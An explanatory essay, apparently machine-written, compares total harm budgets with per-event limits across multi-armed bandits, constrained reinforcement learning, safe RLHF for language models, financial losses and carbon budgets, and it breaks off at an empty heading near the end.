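# When aggregate budgets suit safety and when harms demand per-event limits

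## Two ways to limit harm while a system learns

A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes take actions with unknown effects, and some of those actions do harm. Engineers and statisticians limit this harm in two main ways. A harm budget caps the total harm over many decisions, however it is distributed among them. A per-event limit caps the harm of each action or outcome, regardless of how little harm the others do. A speed limit works per event, because an hour of slow driving does not permit ten minutes at double the limit. The choice between them arises in drug trials, power grids and robotics, and with AI systems that act in the world while they are still learning.

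### Exploration and the bandit model

In an early trial of a cancer drug, a doctor chooses among a handful of dose levels, usually between three and ten, whose toxicity is unknown. As patients arrive one by one, the doctor gives each of them a dose and sees whether a harmful side effect follows. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, describe the aim as finding the dose whose probability of toxicity is closest to a target set beforehand, typically between 0.2 and 0.35. The target is above zero because doctors commonly assume that, with drugs that kill cells, a more toxic dose also works better against the tumour. Too high a dose poisons the patient and too low a dose leaves the disease untreated, but the doctor can learn which doses are too high or too low only by giving them to people. Trying actions with unknown effects in order to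 learn from the results is called exploration.

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler's choice among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a learner has $K$ possible actions, called arms, and $T$ rounds. A round is one decision and its outcome. In each round, the learner picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions never change, but the learner does not know them and sees only the reward from the arm it picked. In the drug trial, the arms are doses and the rounds are patients. A learner that always picks arm 1 will never find out whether arm 2 is better, so it has to explore.

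Regret measures how well the learner does:

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm picked in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm. Regret is the total reward expected from picking the best arm in all $T$ rounds, minus the total expected from the arms the learner actually picked. If the best treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 40%, each patient who receives the worse one adds 0.2 to the regret. Fifty such patients add ten, or ten fewer cures on average.

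Slivkins shows that a learner that tries every arm a fixed number of times and then sticks with the apparent winner has regret that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, while one that drops each arm as soon as the evidence rules it out has regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. In both cases the regret per round shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. Aziz and colleagues cite a 1985 result by the statisticians Lai and Robbins that any learner that performs well on every problem of this kind must pick each inferior arm a number of times that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. A learner that starts out ignorant therefore can't avoid some bad choices, but a limit on harm can restrict how many it makes or how bad each one may be.

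### The harm budget

Reward alone does not register harm, so the model needs a second number for each round, a cost $c_t$. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, built the model that most later work on budgets starts from. Its name comes from the puzzle of packing items into a sack of limited size. The learner sees both a reward and a cost after each choice, and may continue only as long as

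$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_t \le B$$

The total harm from all rounds so far must not exceed the budget $B$. The process stops in the first round that takes the total over $B$. Since each round causes at most one unit of harm, the overshoot is at most one unit. A variant that rules out any action that could exceed the budget behaves in essentially the same way.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues had supplies in mind, such as a retailer's fixed stock, an advertiser's spending, or the materials used up in a medical trial. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, apply the same formula to side effects, setting the budget at the tolerated average times the number of patients. Turning a supply budget into a harm budget is a substantive step because it treats different patients' side effects as interchangeable, like items of stock.

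In an ordinary bandit the best plan is to play one arm for ever, but a budget can make it better to mix arms and adjust the mixture to what remains. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore measure regret against an ideal policy that knows every arm's averages in advance and plans how to use the budget. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their learner loses a fraction of about $\sqrt{m/B}$ of that policy's reward, where $m$ is the number of arms and $B$ is the budget, plus a further fraction that shrinks as the attainable reward grows. They also prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

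In that bound, the harm from each round is between 0 and 1, so $B$ is the number of worst-case rounds the budget allows. With ten arms and a $B$ of 1,000, the share lost to the budget is around a tenth. If $B$ is only ten, everything is lost and the bound guarantees nothing. The mathematics of harm budgets therefore relies on the worst single harm being small compared with the total budget.

In a bandit, one round does not alter the next. A robot or an automated ventilator changes its own situation as it acts, and for such cases researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the learner moves through a series of states and chooses its actions by a policy: a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The version with costs is the constrained Markov decision process, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a monograph of 1999. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues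 (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give its standard constraint as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that could happen under the policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later costs count for less than earlier ones. The policy's discounted total cost must average at most $d$ over many repetitions of an episode, such as one drive or one course of treatment.

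Both formulas cap a sum, but the knapsack budget limits the realised cost, the harm that actually occurs in one run, and halts the run when the budget is used up. The Markov constraint limits the expected cost, the average harm over many repetitions. Leaving discounting aside, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one has an expected cost of 1. It satisfies a limit of $d = 1$, and nothing in the constraint interrupts the bad episode. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) lists limits on expected totals and budgets that halt the learning process as distinct lines of work.

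A learner can also do harm during exploration even if its final policy satisfies the Markov constraint. Many algorithms enforce the constraint by penalizing cost, raising the penalty while the policy exceeds $d$ and lowering it when the policy is below $d$. The learner may break the limit while the penalty is still adjusting. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find that algorithms for cumulative limits usually aim to reach the required safety only after convergence, once learning has settled.

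### The per-event limit

A per-event limit puts the same condition on every round:

$$c_t \le \xi \quad \text{for every round } t$$

A per-event limit requires the safety cost of every round to stay at or below $\xi$, however low it is in other rounds. In the strict form that Wachi and colleagues describe, this condition must hold with probability 1. The examples that Kushwaha and colleagues collect are mostly physical: the torque on a robot's joints, the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle, the pressure in a chemical reactor, and the size of a single drug dose. Excessive torque can permanently ruin a robot's hardware in one round, and moderate torque afterward does not repair it.

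Chen and colleagues bring this kind of limit into the bandit model, with clinical trials as their motive. Each arm has an average risk $\nu$ as well as an average reward, and an arm is safe if $\nu$ is no greater than a tolerated level $\alpha$. Their regret charges every round with the larger of two amounts, the reward lost against the best safe arm or the excess of risk over $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(\mu^* - \mu(a_t),\; \nu(a_t) - \alpha\right)$$

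Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best safe arm. A dose that is too dangerous counts against the learner even if it cures more people than any safe dose. Even with only two arms, this makes the learner behave very differently from one under a budget. Because the learner does not know at first which arms are unsafe, it will still sometimes pick them. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of unsafe picks grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That is a strong result for a trial with thousands of patients, but it does not help when even one unsafe pick is unacceptable.

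It is tempting to say that a per-event limit checks every round and a budget checks only the end. Wachi and colleagues show why that is wrong. Any budget can take the form of a limit on each round, if the limit equals whatever remains:

$$c_t \le B - (c_1 + \dots + c_{t-1})$$

A budget allows more harm in a given round if the system caused less in earlier rounds, whereas a per-event limit does not. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) explains that a learner with a knapsack constraint, which is a total budget, can "bank" what it doesn't use in one round and "spend" it later on a high-reward action.

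A small enough limit on the harm at each step also limits the total. For example, if no step causes more than 0.1 units of harm and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 10. But a limit of 10 on the total still allows a single step that causes 10 units of harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, therefore call the per-step limit the tighter of the two. It also rules out many courses of action whose total harm would have been acceptable.

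### Three choices inside every limit

"Per-event" and "total" describe only the span a limit covers. Whoever sets the limit must also decide what quantity it caps and whether it applies to the average or the actual outcome. People discussing safety often settle these questions together without noticing.

A limit can apply to harm itself or to the probability of harm. The same formula can cover both. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the expected total for an episode is in effect the probability of a crash. The two limits still control different things, because the probability of harm can be high without any harm occurring. A risk budget is a limit on probability, since it caps the total probability that a stated catastrophe happens over a stated period.

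A limit on harm can cover one event, one episode, the learner's whole life or a span in between. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) gives the learner a fixed allowance per round and requires the running total to stay below the allowance accumulated so far. The learner can carry unused allowance forward but cannot use future allowance early. The span matters a great deal for probabilistic guarantees. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) points out that a guarantee which may fail with probability $\delta$ at each step permits about $\delta T$ failures over $T$ steps. At 1% and 10,000 steps, that is about 100 failures.

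The choice between expected and realised value is independent of the other two choices. Chen and colleagues' limit applies to every patient, but it restricts the dose's average risk, not the patient's actual outcome. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes mixed forms, which limit the probability that the realised total exceeds a threshold.

| Example of a limit | What it caps | Span | Value it binds |
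|---|---|---|---|
| The torque on a robot's joint never exceeds its maximum | harm | event | realised |
| The average severity of side effects at the dose each patient receives stays below a set level | harm | event | expected |
| A robot's wear per task stays below a set level on average | harm | episode | expected |
| A trial stops once its side effects reach a set total | harm | lifetime | realised |
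| The chance of a crash during one landing stays below a set level | probability | episode | expected (the average of a yes-or-no outcome) |
| The chance that a stated catastrophe ever happens stays below a set level | probability | lifetime | expected (the average of a yes-or-no outcome) |

### The rule of thumb in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning already have a view on which limit suits which harm. Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that a limit on an episode's total suits problems such as energy consumption and the overuse of resources, while a limit at every step is "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction for electricity grids, where most constraints must hold at every instant, but a cumulative limit is an option if temporary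 violations are tolerable.

The reasons given are largely practical. Zhang and colleagues observe that when designers set the permitted total close to zero to prevent all accidents, the learner often either stops improving or exceeds the limit. An episode may also run to thousands of steps, and a total gives little indication of which ones caused an accident. This is a good argument about what algorithms can handle, but it leaves open whether two half-sized accidents are as bad as one full-sized accident, or whether restraint one day can justify damage the next. Zhang and colleagues are also concerned with the safety of the finished policy, and they explicitly do not require training to be free of violations.

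Researchers do not always follow the rule in practice. The power-systems review describes work that converts voltage limits, which would ordinarily hold at every instant, into limits on discounted totals, and gives simplicity as one motive for such conversions. In medicine, Kushwaha and colleagues list the maximum dose per administration among the limits that must hold at every step, but elsewhere suggest a cap on the expected total of a treatment's adverse effects. Energy use and collisions are easy to classify, but the rule has to be tested on harder cases such as emissions, cumulative doses and small probabilities of disaster.

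## What a total budget permits and a limit per round forbids

A harm budget and a per-event limit can lead to very different decisions. Chen and colleagues use a two-arm example to argue that a limit on total harm is the wrong safety limit for a clinical trial. Arm 1 is a mild treatment with an average reward of 1/2 and a risk of 0. Arm 2 has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1, so it always works and always harms the patient.

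Suppose the tolerated average risk is 0.05 and the trial treats 10,000 patients, one per round. The harm budget is then 0.05 × 10,000 = 500. Giving a patient arm 2 uses one unit of the budget and brings half a unit more reward than arm 1, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It gives arm 2 to 500 patients and arm 1 to the other 9,500. This harms 500 people and brings a total reward of 5,250, which is 5% more than the 5,000 from giving everyone arm 1.

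None of this harm comes from ignorance, because the planner who follows this policy knows both arms from the start and has no need to explore. Regret under a budget measures the learner against this planner, so a learner that harms nobody has a regret of 250 in this trial and 2,500 in a trial ten times as long. A learner with low regret must therefore keep pulling the harmful arm, in proportion to the length of the trial. As it learns better, the share of its patients that it harms approaches 5%.

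### How harmless rounds pay for harmful ones

Every round with arm 1 falls 0.05 below the tolerated level, and every round with arm 2 exceeds it by 0.95. Nineteen patients on arm 1 therefore offset one patient on arm 2. Under a budget, only the net sum counts:

$$\sum_{t}\left(\nu(a_t)-\alpha\right) = 9{,}500 \times (-0.05) + 500 \times 0.95 = 0$$

To stop a learner from banking low cost and spending it later, *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* adds up only the amounts by which rounds exceed the limit:

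$$\sum_{t}\max\left(0,\;\nu(a_t)-\alpha\right) = 500 \times 0.95 = 475$$

A round below the limit now contributes zero instead of a credit that can offset rounds above it. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama make the same change in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022). They accept offsetting as a model of resource use but call it inadmissible where safety is critical.

The case for a limit per round rests on the clinical trial. Giving some patients a useless placebo does not make it acceptable to give others a harmful dose, because the patients who are spared are not the ones who suffer. The argument needs a premise about harm as well as the mathematics. If the side effect mattered only because it occupied one of 500 hospital beds, the total would be the right thing to limit. But if it matters because of what it does to the patient, the budgeted policy is hard to defend. If full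 efficacy is worth the side effect, all 10,000 patients should get arm 2 and the limit is too strict. If it isn't, arm 2 is a bad choice for each of the 500 who get it, however many others get arm 1.

A limit on the average risk of a randomised policy has the same fault as a total budget. A rule that gives each patient arm 2 with probability 0.05 meets the limit in every round but still harms about 500 people.

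### A penalty for each round

Chen and colleagues instead propose the regret formula from the previous section, which counts the larger of lost reward and excess risk in each round. In the example, the best safe arm is arm 1. Pulling arm 2 loses no reward, since it brings half a unit more than arm 1, but its excess risk is 0.95. The regret for that round is therefore 0.95, and the extra reward does not reduce it. The budgeted planner's 500 harmful pulls, which added no regret under the total budget, now add 475.

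Chen and colleagues pair this formula with an algorithm that they call doubly optimistic:

1. In the first rounds, pull every arm once.
2. For each arm, use the results so far to work out the lowest average risk and the highest average reward that are still plausible.
3. Exclude every arm whose lowest plausible risk is above the tolerated level.
4. Among the remaining arms, pull the one with the highest plausible reward. Record the outcome and return to step 2.

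The safety algorithm is optimistic about risk so that the best safe arm stays available even if its first few patients happen to do badly. An unsafe arm also stays available at first, but each pull adds evidence against it, until even its lowest plausible risk is too high.

This is what keeps the growth in unsafe pulls logarithmic. For an unsafe arm whose reward is at least as high as that of the best safe arm, the leading term of the bound on those pulls is

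$$\frac{\log T}{d(\nu \,\|\, \alpha)}, \qquad d(\nu\,\|\,\alpha)=\nu\log\frac{\nu}{\alpha}+(1-\nu)\log\frac{1-\nu}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from an arm with risk $\nu$ become implausible for an arm with risk $\alpha$. In the example, $d(1\,\|\,0.05) = \log 20 \approx 3.0$ and $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, so the leading term is about 3 harmful pulls, compared with the 500 that the budget allowed.

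Methods built for totals and averages do badly on this measure even when mixing arms brings no benefit. Chen and colleagues simulated a problem in which one safe arm gave as much reward as the only unsafe one. Over 50,000 rounds, their algorithm pulled the unsafe arm about 550 times. The two comparison methods, one for total limits and one for limits on a randomised policy's average, pulled it at least 8,000 times.

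### What the figure of three leaves out

The leading term describes very long trials. At 10,000 rounds, the rest of the bound also matters. It includes a term that grows with $\log\log T$ and constants that become large when an arm's risk or reward is close to the relevant threshold. To decide what is still plausible, the algorithm uses a margin that widens slowly with time, $\log(t(\log t)^3)$ in round $t$. With this margin, the example gives six harmful pulls, in rounds 2, 5, 18, 89 and 608 and around round 5,130.

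By round 5,130, arm 2 has harmed all five patients who received it. The algorithm still gives it to a sixth, because the margin has widened just enough to make a true risk of 0.05 plausible again. In a longer trial, a seventh and an eighth patient would also receive it, at increasingly long intervals.

| Policy over 10,000 rounds | Total reward | Patients harmed | Regret against the budgeted planner | Regret charged per round |
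|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 for everyone | 5,000 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Arm 2 for 500 patients | 5,250 | 500 | 0 | 475 |
| Doubly optimistic algorithm | 5,003 | 6 | 247 | 5.7 |

The algorithm also looks better in this example because arm 2 is so obviously harmful. If arm 2's risk were 0.06, just above the limit, the leading term would be about 9,300 pulls out of 10,000. Each of those pulls would exceed the limit by only 0.01, so the count overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the regret as a better measure than the number of unsafe pulls.

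Real doses lie between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took efficacy and infection rates from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug and set the tolerated infection rate at 21%. Two of the five dose levels exceeded it, with rates of 25.9% and 29.3%. For these data, the bound's leading term allows about 750 unsafe doses in 10,000 rounds. The simulated runs stayed well below the bound, but they lasted 50,000 rounds, far longer than an ordinary drug trial.

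### Nausea and death

Step 1 of the algorithm gives every dose to at least one patient, including any lethal dose, and the penalty comes only after the patient has taken it. In the two-arm example, it may be reasonable for six patients to have nausea in order to learn which treatment to use. If arm 2 were lethal, the same run would kill six patients and record a regret of 5.7.

Chen and colleagues design for the milder case in their paper on linear bandits, where an action is a combination of quantities such as the amounts of several drugs. Their clinical example of a permissible excess is a few patients having more nausea than the doctors wanted. They give two reasons why a limit may sometimes be exceeded. The body's response is often continuous, so a liver score slightly past the safe level has almost the same effect as one just inside it. The limit also applies to an average, so even a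 permitted dose will harm some patients. They conclude that "persistent small violations, or occasional large violations" are acceptable for the long-run operation of a system. Their reasons support small violations, but an occasional large one is acceptable only if the patient or the system recovers from it.

Tolerating small violations does have a large benefit. Chen and colleagues prove that if violations below a fixed small size do not count, lost reward and the remaining violations both grow only as $(\log T)^2$. Without that allowance, for every method there are problems where one of the two grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

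According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, a learner can keep its violations at zero, with high probability, only if it starts with an action already known to be safe. One version of the paper's algorithm finds a promising action, then moves it far enough towards the known safe one to guarantee safety. The closer the known safe action is to the limit, the less room there is to explore and the higher the bound on regret.

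### Violations that cancel across episodes

Offsetting also occurs in constrained reinforcement learning, where the limit usually applies to the expected cost of an episode. The learner revises its policy between episodes, so one episode's policy may exceed the limit and the next may fall below it. Suppose the limit is 10 and the expected costs of successive policies alternate between 16 and 4. The differences from the limit, +6 and −6, cancel, so the net violation after 100 episodes is zero even though 50 of the policies exceeded the limit by 6. Adding only the excesses gives a total violation of 300.

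Training with an adjustable penalty for exceeding the limit naturally produces such swings. Later caution can also offset early violations in the total, though it does not help the patients or passengers in the early rounds. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 result showing that, in bandits with aggregate limits, a learner with some prior information about the problem can bring its net violation to zero or below and keep it there.

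They also cite work from 2020 by Efroni and others that measures violation episode by episode and shows that the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Under this measure, a safe episode cannot cancel a violation in another. But the measure still sums harm within each episode, so a quiet hour can offset a dangerous minute.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that methods with an adjustable penalty guarantee the limit only on average over the successive versions of a policy. An engineer can deploy that average when the problem is small, but nobody can usefully average the parameters of successive versions of a large language model, so the version people use may have no such guarantee.

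### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which uses two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The harm score is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a safe one. Training makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score at or below zero.

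In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identify a fault in this constraint that they call "safety compensation". If a model answers one question with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though its second answer is harmful.

Offsetting can go further here than in the drug trial. A patient on arm 1 could contribute a credit of at most 0.05, because harm cannot fall below zero, but the cost of an answer has no lower limit. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues describe, the cost is the logarithm of the odds that people would label the answer unsafe. A cost of −5 means a probability of about 0.7%, and −10 means about 0.005%. Going from −5 to −10 hardly makes anyone safer, yet it adds five units of credit, enough to cancel an answer with a cost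 of 5, which people would label unsafe with a probability above 99%.

Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in training by starting from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ of each answer with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$. In each round of training, RePO separates the model's safe answers from its unsafe ones. It scores the safe answers only on helpfulness, so making them even safer doesn't raise their score. For unsafe answers, it subtracts a penalty on their cost from the helpfulness score. The penalty's weight rises, up to a ceiling, as long as any answer is unsafe, and it never falls.

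The table gives results for two small open models. One safety rate comes from the cost model and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4 acting as a judge.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
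| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show the offsetting. Both models easily met the average constraint, yet the cost model rated 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's as unsafe. RePO scored better than Safe RLHF on both measures of safety and on helpfulness. The cost model's figures deserve some caution because it also supplied the training signal. GPT-4, a more independent judge, still found more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every answer, but the proof allows the penalty to grow without bound. With a ceiling on the penalty, RePO removes the credit for very safe answers but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is safe.

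### Work since RePO

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the average constraint as the standard objective. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a practical reason for using an average: a limit on every answer would have to hold for every possible response, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps the average because, it argues, enforcing the limit on every sample would make training focus on the single worst violation and produce brittle results. These are serious objections to per-answer limits as a training method, but the offsetting that an average permits can still do harm.

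Several papers from 2026 propose constraints that fall between an average and an absolute limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method compares the new model with a reference model at each quantile, from the safest answers to the most harmful, and can give extra weight to the harmful end. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. For five of the paper's seven variants the figure was between 94% and 97%, and for the other two it was 92% and 88%. The variant that reached 97% counted only the most harmful share of answers. It gave fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF even though its average cost was higher, but it also scored lower for helpfulness.

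Another option is to limit how often failures happen. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study models that lose some safety during further training. They prove that a limit on the average loss of safety still allows frequent failures, even when gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. An average limit of 0.05 allows almost half of all examples to exceed 0.1. Their method instead lets at most a set fraction of examples, 5% in the main experiments, get worse by more than a threshold.

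They tested their method by training models on data in which half of the examples were harmful. In one test, a model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 54.6% of the test prompts after ordinary training and to 34.0% after training with their method, about its rate before training. On a model with 9 billion parameters, two rival defences did slightly better than theirs. None of the rivals in the main comparison limits the average, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of limiting the fraction rather than the average. A 5% limit on deterioration also does not mean that only 5% of answers are harmful, because the starting model was already far from safe.

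A limit on the fraction of failures also permits arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare, as Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object in *Every Sample Counts*. They give each training example its own limit and penalty weight, so good performance on an easy example cannot offset poor performance on a difficult one. Where a limit is too strict, the method loosens it for that example, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount. Across three tasks, they report fewer extreme violations than with average constraints, with performance largely intact. However, the limits apply to training examples, and a deployed model also receives other questions.

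In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) keeps the total budget but changes what counts toward it. Each answer to a harmful request receives a probability of being harmful, and the average probability must not exceed 10%. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, an extremely safe answer lowers the average hardly more than a safe one does. A second budget limits refusals of legitimate requests to 10%.

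At first the budgets barely worked, because the scoring model was good at ranking answers but poor at estimating rates. It estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%. Training therefore penalised refusals as though there were too many, which worked against the limit on harm. After Han corrected the scores, the rate of harmful answers to new adversarial prompts fell to 4.8%, from 7.6% with uncorrected scores and 8.9% under standard training without budgets.

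## Harms that add up: money, emissions and cumulative doses

The objection to offsetting one patient's harm against another's does not apply to a shop that makes up on Tuesday for money it lost on Monday. A harm budget suits the shop because five conditions hold:

1. The total damage depends only on the sum of the harm, whether it comes in many small portions or a few large ones.
2. Units of harm are interchangeable across times, places and victims.
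3. The most that a single action can add is small compared with the budget.
4. Somebody measures the spending before the budget runs out.
5. The people in charge can then stop the activity.

Harm is fungible if its units are interchangeable and only the total matters. In symbols, if $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the separate portions, the damage is

$$D = f(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n)$$

The function $f$ must rise with the total, but it doesn't have to be linear. The total is the right quantity to limit because the harms are fungible. The limit is enforceable when actions are small, measurement is timely and there is a working way to stop.

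Measuring and stopping both take time, so the people in charge have to act before the balance reaches zero. Suppose harm accrues at a rate $r$, reports arrive after a delay $L$, and the activity then winds down in a straight line over a time $W$. The harm still to come is

$$r\left(L + \tfrac{W}{2}\right)$$

and at least that much of the budget must be left when the reported total triggers the stop.

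The table applies the conditions to money, carbon dioxide (CO2), doxorubicin (a cancer drug that damages the heart) and mercury from power stations (which builds up in fish).

| Condition | Money | CO2 | Doxorubicin, one patient | Mercury, national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum matters | yes, short of bankruptcy | nearly, for warming | roughly, though the schedule matters | no |
| Units are interchangeable | yes, if one party bears the losses | yes, for warming | over time, but not between patients | not between places |
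| Each action is small | usually | yes | each dose is about a tenth of the limit | yes nationally, often not for one lake |
| Spending is measured in time | yes | emissions fairly well, the balance poorly | yes, for the dose | yes for emissions, late for fish |
| The activity can stop | usually at once | only over decades | yes, by changing treatment | over a few years |

### Money

Suppose a retailer lets a pricing algorithm lose up to $10,000 while it tries new prices. Ten losses of $100 cost the owner the same as one loss of $1,000, whichever product or week they come from. A single sale risks a few dollars, the till records it immediately, and the owner can restore the old prices in seconds. If the algorithm loses at most $50 an hour and the owner checks the accounts hourly, a reserve of $50 is enough to cover losses between checks.

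The case for a total budget depends largely on one party bearing all the losses. Losing $100 hurts a poor customer more than a rich one, so an acceptable total across customers can include serious harm to a few of them. The retailer can fix this by refunding whoever overpaid, which moves the loss back to the company. Few other harms can be transferred between people this way.

A large enough loss also bankrupts the company, so the last dollar before bankruptcy matters far more than the first. Losses can reach that point quickly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and cost the firm about $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. With a loss limit of $50 million and a check every ten minutes, the loss would have been about twice the limit by the first check. Financial loss is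 the harm best suited to a budget, but only if the company can measure and stop losses before they exceed it.

### Why warming follows total emissions

Warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated the ratio at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

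This near-proportionality comes from effects that happen to cancel. As CO2 builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before. But the oceans and the land also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more stays in the air. The timing of emissions matters little for a similar reason. After emissions stop, the ocean continues to absorb CO2, which cools the surface, but it also takes up less heat, which warms the surface. These effects roughly balance for decades. Their location matters little because winds spread the gas around the world. A tonne emitted in Oslo in 1990 and a tonne emitted in Lagos in 2026 therefore add about the same amount to the temperature.

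Published carbon budgets grow by nearly the same amount for each extra tenth of a degree of warming. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists budgets of 170 billion tonnes of CO2 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Each extra tenth of a degree therefore adds about 178 billion tonnes between 1.5 and 1.7°C, and about 177 billion between 1.7 and 2°C. The IPCC's ratio of warming to emissions would add about 220 billion. The budgets allow less because they leave room for warming from other pollutants.

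Methane, by contrast, lasts only about a decade in the air, so the warming it causes depends mostly on recent emissions rather than on the total since the industrial revolution. A yearly limit therefore suits methane better than a budget for total emissions over all time.

The damage from warming is not necessarily proportional to emissions, since each further degree can do more damage than the last. The timing of emissions also matters if the temperature overshoots the limit, because removing CO2 later could lower the total but would not restore species that died out in the meantime. A carbon budget therefore limits the peak temperature well but limits the resulting damage only indirectly.

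### How much carbon is left

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. Health Policy Watch reported that the paper put the remaining carbon budget at 130 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The newest figure is 150 billion tonnes, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November. The project expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so either budget would last less than four years at that rate.

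The 50% reflects uncertainty about how much warming a tonne causes. A carbon budget is still a harm budget, because emitters use up tonnes rather than probability. But the size of the budget depends heavily on the chosen probability. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives only 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance, and projected that the world would use them up during 2026.

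Scientists can estimate CO2 emissions more precisely than the remaining carbon budget. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at 8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry and 70% for CO2 from land use. Because land use contributes only about a tenth of the total, the uncertainty in a year's total emissions is also about a tenth. Scientists also revise their estimates of past emissions. The latest edition of the Global Carbon Project's accounts raised its estimate of historical fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

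The balance can move by far more than that. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimate stayed at 130 billion because a reassessment showed that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, according to Climate Change Tracker. The Global Carbon Project's figure fell by 20 billion tonnes between its last two editions, less than half of one year's emissions. Similar revisions could also shrink the estimate, so an operator who planned to use all of the estimated budget would be taking a large risk.

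The accounts must also use the same definitions as the budget. Forster and colleagues compare two ways of counting CO2 from land. The global estimate they use counts land use as a source of about 5 billion tonnes a year over the past decade. National inventories count it as a sink of 3.8 billion, mainly because they include forest growth that extra CO2 in the air has stimulated on managed land. If governments measured their emissions with the inventories and compared them with a budget based on the global estimate, they would undercount by almost 9 billion tonnes a year, about 7% of the remaining budget.

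### Irreversible harm can still have a budget

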